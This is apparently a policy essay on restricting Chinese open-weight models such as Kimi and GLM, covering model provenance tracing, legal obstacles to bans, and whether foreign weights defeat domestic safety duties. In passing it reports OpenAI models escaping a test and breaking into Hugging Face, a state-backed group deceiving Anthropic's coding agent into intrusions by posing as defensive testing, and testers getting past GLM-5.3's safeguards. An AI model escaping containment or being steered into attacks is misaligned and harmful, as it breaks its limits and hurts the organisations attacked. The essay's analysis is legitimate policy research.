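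A model can also have several ancestors through a chain of fine-tuning. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a statistical test to find all of them at a chosen confidence level, rather than only the most likely parent.

Investigators often can't get the suspect model's weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) considers the common case where they have the original model's weights but can only send questions to the suspect model. They can then look for unusual patterns that appear in both models' answers. *Stemma* (2026) warns that these patterns can change with the prompt, the way a company deploys the model, or further training. It tries to reduce this problem by sorting answers into a limited set of choices, so that differences in wording matter less.

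Another method checks for traces of the order of a model's training data, because later examples leave a stronger mark than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses these traces to test whether a text came from a derivative of a particular model. The method could help Moonshot prove that someone had used Kimi, but it would be less useful to American investigators, who don't have Moonshot's training records.

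These methods are less reliable when someone tries to defeat them. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberate attacks have beaten fingerprints that researchers once considered robust. Comparing weights also can't detect distillation, because the new model can start from different weights. A ban's text could cover distilled models, but investigators would need other evidence, such as account records, to find them.

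### How the public learned about Composer 2

Anysphere launched Cursor's Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the Chinese model behind it, Kimi K2.5. Users exposed it without any of these methods when they noticed a model name in a web address that the software used. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, on Cursor's forum, one of them asked about it and why the company hadn't displayed Kimi's name, as the model's licence requires of very large products. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

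A company trying to evade a ban would have changed that name. Anysphere sells access to Composer through Cursor, so outsiders couldn't compare Composer's weights with Kimi's. A regulator with the power to demand the weights could have compared them, but it would first have needed a reason to suspect Anysphere.

Proving the connection would still not settle whether Composer 2 was Chinese. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind the model, and VentureBeat reported that the rest came from Cursor's own training. On those figures, Anysphere used about three times as much computation as Moonshot. That is far above the EU's one-third threshold, so the European Commission would probably treat Anysphere as the provider of a new model. Yet the House Homeland Security Committee used Cursor as an example of American dependence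 on Chinese AI.

Composer 2.5 also began with Kimi K2.5's weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If a ban covered derivatives, Anysphere would have to start again from another model and repeat much of its own training. Switching models costs much more for a company that has spent heavily on improving Kimi than for one that has only plugged it into its product.

### Who would comply

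MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that a ban on dangerous open-weight models would work because people need hubs such as Hugging Face, or cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to obtain or run them. American law can reach all of these companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings disagrees, and told CNBC that it is "ultimately impossible" to ban weights that are freely available online.

A ban could remove Kimi from most American businesses while leaving copies easy to find. MacCarthy underestimates the alternatives to American companies, which include Chinese hubs, torrents, foreign hosts and, for small models, an ordinary laptop. But a company needs more than the weights to run a large model for thousands of customers, and Taboga notes that customers often buy a complete service with computing, support and a contract.

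Large companies would have little reason to break a ban. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said the company uses GLM-5.2 and Kimi and has cut its AI spending nearly in half, according to Tom's Hardware. Those savings would not justify risking large fines or trouble with its auditors and financial regulators.

The TikTok ban offers some evidence of how large companies respond to such laws. When it took effect in January 2025, Apple and Google faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing the app, and they removed it from their stores. President Trump suspended enforcement almost immediately, but both companies restored the app only in February, after the attorney general assured them that they would not be penalised. The newsletter polispandit points out that the ban then went unenforced for a year. Apple and Google obeyed the law when they thought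 the government might enforce it, so enforcing a ban may depend as much on political will as on technology.

| Who | Likely response to a ban | Risks that would fall |
|---|---|---|
| American hubs and hosts | Remove the model and obvious copies | Casual misuse, since fewer people would find or rent the model |
| Large businesses | Switch to another model | Flawed code, hijacked agents, biased answers and possible backdoors in their products |
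| Startups | Mostly switch, though some might use a foreign host or an unlabelled derivative | The same risks, but less reliably |
| Individuals | Stop using the app if it becomes inconvenient; many would keep small models | Personal data sent to China |
| Criminals and foreign attackers | Keep using the model | Very few |

A ban would protect people much better from models that they or their suppliers use than from models that other people use. Criminals who needed rented servers to run Kimi K3 would lose access to American hosts, but they could look for foreign ones.

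### Why Americans can still download GLM

The Commerce Department added Z.ai and nine others to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. American companies need a licence to send them anything that US export rules cover, and the department reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

None of this stopped Z.ai from releasing new models to Americans. In June 2026, just as the US government was restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models, Z.ai announced that it would publish GLM-5.2 without access restrictions (Quartz, 2026).

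Downloading GLM is legal because the Entity List restricts only exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the list, explains in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) that it has no jurisdiction over imports and that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed company. BIS does call any dealings with a listed company a "red flag" and advises caution.

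Suppose a programmer in Ohio downloads GLM-5.3 and fine-tunes it. The download sends nothing to Z.ai that needs a licence. Emailing Z.ai the improved weights or unpublished technical advice could be an export to a listed company. But if the programmer posted the improved weights publicly on Hugging Face, Z.ai could probably download them legally.

The difference comes from an exemption for published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, most unclassified software and technology is exempt from the export rules once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exemption has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun, but none for AI weights.

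The US government briefly had a rule that controlled exports of advanced model weights, but it exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

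Uren (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, July 2026) thought the administration seemed certain to add more Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. Adding Moonshot would leave its Kimi models as easy to download as GLM.

Coinbase used GLM-5.2 even though the government had blacklisted its developer, Z.ai. This suggests that blacklisting a developer doesn't reliably deter even a large, regulated company when using the model remains legal. The case is poor evidence that a ban on downloads would fail, because the government has never tried to impose one.

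### Are weights speech?

A ban would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Opponents would cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The government required a licence because its export rules treated the program as a weapon. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech, since programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The decision is influential but not binding, because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

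People can't read a list of billions of weights the way they can read source code. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

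By contrast, an essay in Lawfare, a legal website, argues that language models represent human expression and so have a claim to count as pure speech. If so, a law against them would face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a government to pass. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, takes a position in between, accepting that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) still considers the question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

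Rozenshtein has the better argument about Kimi's weights themselves, because Moonshot doesn't publish them to communicate a message. But a ban would also affect Americans who want to study the weights, write about them or create something with them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, probably has no First Amendment rights, but Hugging Face and American researchers do.

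### What the TikTok ruling would allow

The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law raised a First Amendment question. It applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, asking whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and avoided restricting much more speech than necessary. The Court found that preventing China from collecting data on TikTok's 170 million American users was enough to justify the law.

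That reasoning would support a ban on Kimi's app quite well, but it would be much weaker for a ban on running Kimi on a company's own server in Ohio, because the model sends no data to China from there. If the government cited the risk of backdoors instead, it would have no public proof of one, and if it cited cyberattacks, it would have to explain why an equally capable American model remained legal.

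TikTok could also stay in the United States if ByteDance sold it, but a sale of Moonshot would not affect the weights Moonshot had already published.

The reasons politicians give for a ban could matter in court. In *TikTok*, the Court relied on concerns about data collection, not about China manipulating what users saw. If Congress banned Chinese models because they repeat Communist Party propaganda, a court would be more likely to see the law as targeting particular ideas and apply strict scrutiny. A law about security in power grids or military software would be easier to defend.

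### The limit on emergency powers

The president would face another obstacle that Congress would not. The supply-chain rules the Commerce Department drafted in 2025, and some proposed sanctions, would rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act's Berman Amendment bars the president from using it to restrict imports or exports of "informational materials", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

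The first Trump administration ran into this limit in 2020, when it tried to restrict TikTok under the same act. Two federal courts blocked the restrictions, partly because they found that TikTok's videos were probably informational materials. President Biden withdrew the orders before any appeals court decided the issue, and Congress later passed the separate law that the Supreme Court upheld.

Opponents of a ban on Kimi could argue that the exemption covers information in any format, and that weights are a file of information drawn from text. The government could reply that a model is a working product, more like Kaspersky's antivirus software than a film or a book. A lawsuit filed in June 2026 argues that Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs are informational materials, and Harvard Law Review considers the argument plausible. But the court may never need to decide the question, because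 Anthropic got its models back online within three weeks.

The legality of a ban could also depend on how an American company obtains the model. According to Harvard Law Review, the exemption in US sanctions rules covers material that already exists. A finished file that anyone can download fits that description fairly well, but a contract under which a host pays Moonshot for a K3 licence and continuing support fits less well. The government would therefore have the strongest legal case against the large hosts that are also most likely to comply.

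As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided:

- whether publishing or downloading weights is protected speech;
- whether weights are informational materials under the emergency powers act;
- whether the *TikTok* ruling extends to a model that sends no data abroad;
- when an American company has changed a Chinese model enough that a ban on Chinese models no longer covers it.

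### Could the EU exclude Chinese models?

The AI Act applies the same rules to models from every country, so it offers no simple way to exclude a model for being Chinese. The Act also aims to let AI products move freely within the EU, so a member state that banned ordinary businesses from using Qwen would probably have to show that the ban was necessary for public security and that a milder rule would not work. The state would have much more freedom over government and military systems, because EU treaties leave national security to member states.

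The EU as a whole could try sanctions. It banned broadcasts by the Russian state channel RT in 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban that July. But the case concerned propaganda from one state-controlled broadcaster during the invasion of Ukraine, and the court's reasoning would not obviously justify excluding every Chinese model.

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members to treat one member's goods or services worse than another's. The rules include security exceptions, but in 2019 a WTO panel ruled that a country's use of them is subject to review. It is unclear how the rules apply to a free download. For now, the European Commission seems to prefer testing to exclusion. According to the Atlantic Council, the Commission's new cybersecurity plan combines stronger model testing with the use of open-source models where appropriate.

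### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A realistic trial of tracing methods would show whether a ban could cover derivatives. An independent laboratory could build 200 products, half of them based on Kimi, and pay some of the builders to hide where their models came from. Investigators would first query the products through an API and then examine the weights. The laboratory would count how many Kimi products the investigators missed and how many companies they wrongly accused.

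If the government restricted American hosts, researchers could measure how much Kimi traffic disappeared and how much moved to foreign hosts or other Chinese models. They would need to examine cyberattacks separately, because business use could fall sharply while criminal use stayed the same.

The clearest court case would involve an American company that downloaded Kimi for free, ran it offline and had no contract with Moonshot. Because no data or money would go to China, the court would have to decide whether the government can ban the weights themselves.

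## Do foreign weights defeat the case for safety duties on domestic developers?

If no government can keep Kimi and GLM away from attackers, it may seem pointless to regulate OpenAI or Anthropic. The argument has three steps:

1. Safety duties slow down or restrict domestic models.
2. Anyone can download foreign weights that are just as capable.
3. So the duties cost the country something and prevent nothing.

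In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) came close to this position in June. He was writing about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because it was so good at hacking. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren agreed with their view, which he summed up as "the genie is out of the bottle". David Sacks similarly said that restricting American open models wouldn't stop China from releasing "the next Kimi".

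Neither man argued against every safety duty, and Uren wrote before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at hacking. The best one at the time, GLM-5.2, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test. An open model comparable to Mythos Preview arrived about two months later.

### What the duties cost

Government action can restrict domestic models. The export order of June 2026 took Anthropic's two best models offline worldwide for almost three weeks. But most safety laws require much less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety information and report incidents, but not to wait before releasing a model.

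Senator Warner's bill would give the National Security Agency 21 days with a model before release, and the developer could run its own tests during that time. In early December, the best closed models led the best open one by 93 days, more than four times as long.

The wait would hurt American open-weight developers more, because users of open models switch quickly to newer ones. Amazon's Ergo was about 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a full three-week wait would have put it about 105 days behind.

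### How far behind the foreign weights are

The 93-day figure comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He takes an open model's score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368.

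The choice of index affects the comparison. On another Artificial Analysis index, Willison found Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka avoided that index because its tests change between versions, making it unsuitable for comparisons over time.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models' hacking ability using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI says the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scored 165 and the newest closed models 171. Some scores are based on only a few tests.

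The House Homeland Security Committee writes that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. The committee relies on Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, a model about five months older.

The House and Epoch figures are closer than they look. Epoch counted back from mid-October, about seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Counting back from the release gives a gap of roughly five months. Raschka's figure for Kimi also depends on the counting date, rising from 64 days when the weights came out to 93 a month later.

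Two government institutes tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that it matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, each attempted five times. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it was nearly seven months behind. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those tests.

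| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in mid-October, about 5 at release |

Whether open models are further behind closed ones at hacking than at other work seems to depend on the model and the tests. Raschka's and Epoch's figures might suggest that they are, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 at hacking.

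How far open models appear to lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a public test, or the test's answers can end up in the training data by accident. An attacker's target is more like a private test, so the longer lag may be the better guide to real attacks.

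Foreign open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed American models, though they tend to catch up with a given model within three to seven months. American open-weight models have no such lead over Chinese ones.

### What a few months buy

AISI describes the gap as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the gap this way by giving defenders Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model existed. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its caution worked, but finding even a fraction of that number would be useful.

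After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and deliver it to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes closed and built attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and passwords from a user who merely visited a malicious page. A delay therefore helps most when the fixes reach users' computers before the open model arrives.

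Lambert doubts that the delay mattered much in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Earlier in the autumn, he had pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little visible damage. He concluded that a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

The problem with this inference is that defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for almost five months when GLM-5.3 came out. If attacks with GLM-5.3 did little damage, that may be partly because defenders had already fixed some of the flaws it would have found. Attackers using the same model in April would have faced weaker defences.

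At the end of October, after a series of serious vulnerabilities and an increase in reported hacks that some people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by his view but said he had become nervous about it. Part of the increase may be good news, since defenders using AI also find and report more flaws.

The time available has been getting shorter. AISI measured a gap in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. In biology, a vaccine can take years, so a delay would help mainly with quicker measures, such as getting laboratories that sell DNA to screen their orders.

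### The harm that a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway:

marginal harm = harm with the release − harm without it

The futility argument assumes this difference is zero once a foreign substitute exists. Suppose a new American model would enable 20 serious break-ins a month if anyone could misuse it freely, and a safety duty would keep attackers from using it. The table shows the first year under different assumptions about the foreign model. All the numbers are invented.

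| Foreign substitute | Break-ins without the duty | Break-ins with the duty | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, available from the first day | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Equally good, available after five months | 240 | 140 | 100 |
| The same, but by then defenders have fixed enough flaws to halve the monthly number | 170 | 70 | 100 |
| Available from the first day, but enables only 12 break-ins a month | 240 | 144 | 96 |

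The duty is useless only if a foreign substitute is equally good and available immediately. Lambert's "acceleration" corresponds to the five-month case, in which attackers eventually get the ability, but the duty delays them by five months and 100 organisations avoid a break-in as a result.

Attackers sometimes use an American company's model even when a foreign open-weight one is available. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 organisations by passing the work off as defensive testing. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group could have run a Chinese model privately, where no American company could have watched it. It presumably chose Anthropic's agent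 because it was better or more convenient.

Anthropic could detect the campaign because it ran the service. A duty to monitor for such attacks and report them would therefore still be useful while closed models remain attractive to attackers, but less so as open models improve and attackers switch to them.

Price could make attackers switch to open-weight models sooner. AISI estimated that a full simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. An attacker might accept a weaker model like DeepSeek V4-Pro because it allows about 70 attempts for the price of one with a closed model.

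Other duties address risks that don't depend on whether attackers can get a substitute. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, their weights were still private. Kimi's existence didn't make that accident any more likely or less harmful. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a substantial share of the near-term risk comes from how companies deploy and contain their models. Rules on containment, incident reporting and protecting weights from theft keep most of their value whatever Moonshot publishes.

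The futility argument is much stronger against a rule that delays an American open-weight model when one at least as capable is already on Hugging Face. If Ergo is weaker than GLM-5.3 at hacking, delaying its release because of its hacking ability would prevent very few attacks. But testers would have to compare each ability separately, because a model that is worse at hacking could still be better at biology.

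### Whether holding back American models slows Chinese ones

The argument also assumes that domestic rules can't affect foreign progress. Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model in January, and a Chinese developer would match it in June. A safety duty delays OpenAI's release to March. If the Chinese developer does its own research, it still finishes in June, and the duty has cut OpenAI's lead from five months to three. If it works mainly by distilling OpenAI's model, it can't start until March and finishes in August, still five months behind.

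The House Homeland Security Committee believes that much of the apparent Chinese progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. It also says that American firms are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. If so, requiring domestic developers to verify customers and watch for mass copying would also slow the development of foreign open-weight models. Safeguards that refuse questions about advanced hacking might slow it too.

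GLM-5.3 is a reason to doubt that Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models. It came close to Mythos Preview in hacking although Anthropic had restricted access to that model. Z.ai may have learned from other American models, or mostly from its own training. Raschka's figures show the gap at release falling from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which could reflect better copying or better research. American companies have recently made distillation harder. If the next few Chinese releases fall further behind and nothing else has changed, copying probably mattered a good deal.

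China also depends on foreign computing hardware. Gomes cites 2025 data from Epoch AI in which the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China had about 15%. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a shortage of chips should become harder to work around. However, DeepSeek trained R1 while American export restrictions were in force, which Gomes takes as evidence that such controls alone can't prevent the development of highly capable models.

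Chip controls are trade rules, and a government could keep them while dropping every safety duty. But they may lengthen the time by which foreign models lag behind domestic ones, which would make a delay at home more useful.

### What China asks of its own developers

Chinese developers also face rules. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Interim Measures for generative AI services that China adopted in 2023 apply to both open and closed models. The measures deal mainly with censorship, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with the dangers of advanced AI, such as abilities the developer didn't expect.

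The measures also regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that wants to offer a chatbot there may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures expressly exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. Moonshot's chatbot for Chinese users is therefore covered, but the measures don't set a separate safety test for publishing weights on Hugging Face.

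China has addressed the more serious dangers mostly through guidance and promises. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of control and help with weapons among the risks of AI, but it is not binding. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was one of the first 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promise to set limits on severe risks and not to release a model they can't keep within those limits. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that cover safety testing before release.

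Developers vary in what they publish about safety. In a September 2025 *Nature* article, DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate and reported better results with an outside filter. Alibaba has published small Qwen3Guard models that companies can use to screen the inputs and outputs of other models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits.

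Z.ai went further by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for safety work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying an open release, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The decision matters more as a precedent than for the protection it gave, because the delay lasted only about two weeks and Anthropic's testers still got past the safeguards easily. The previous model had refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

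Some developers outside China also have weak safety practices. Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The French developer Mistral had published only a framework for filtering inputs.

Beijing could also undermine the futility argument by restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, which the House committee notes it has reportedly considered. A government that had dropped safety duties for domestic developers because Chinese models were always available would then have to reconsider, and by then those developers would be used to working without the duties.

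### Agreements and defences that cover every model

Gomes draws the opposite conclusion from the limits of one country's rules. He thinks national restrictions are unlikely to be enough to contain weights, so he proposes an international body with a role similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Every government can make the futility argument. American officials can point to Kimi, and Chinese officials can point to American models that are ahead of it. If both governments drop their safety duties for this reason, developers in neither country have to meet any, even if both governments would prefer that all developers did. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar problem among companies, where one can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

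An agreement might not need many members at first. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. But inspectors could not keep track of model weights by measuring them, as they do with uranium, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An agreement would therefore have to cover training and the decision to publish, before copies exist.

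Governments have made little progress towards an international agreement. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a declaration that supported open-source AI for the public but didn't address the particular risks of advanced models. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. A government asking China to test models before release would have a stronger case if it already required the same of its own developers, but it could then no longer offer to introduce that requirement in exchange.

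Defences can work without China's agreement. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-assisted attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that attacks by AI models were still noisy and fairly easy to detect. A water company that installs updates promptly and monitors its network is better protected against attacks using Claude or Kimi, and against people who steal passwords.

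Software makers can help by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3's attacks depended on that delay. If Mozilla had delivered each fix as soon as it published the code, the attacks would have failed on every updated browser, no matter who made the model.
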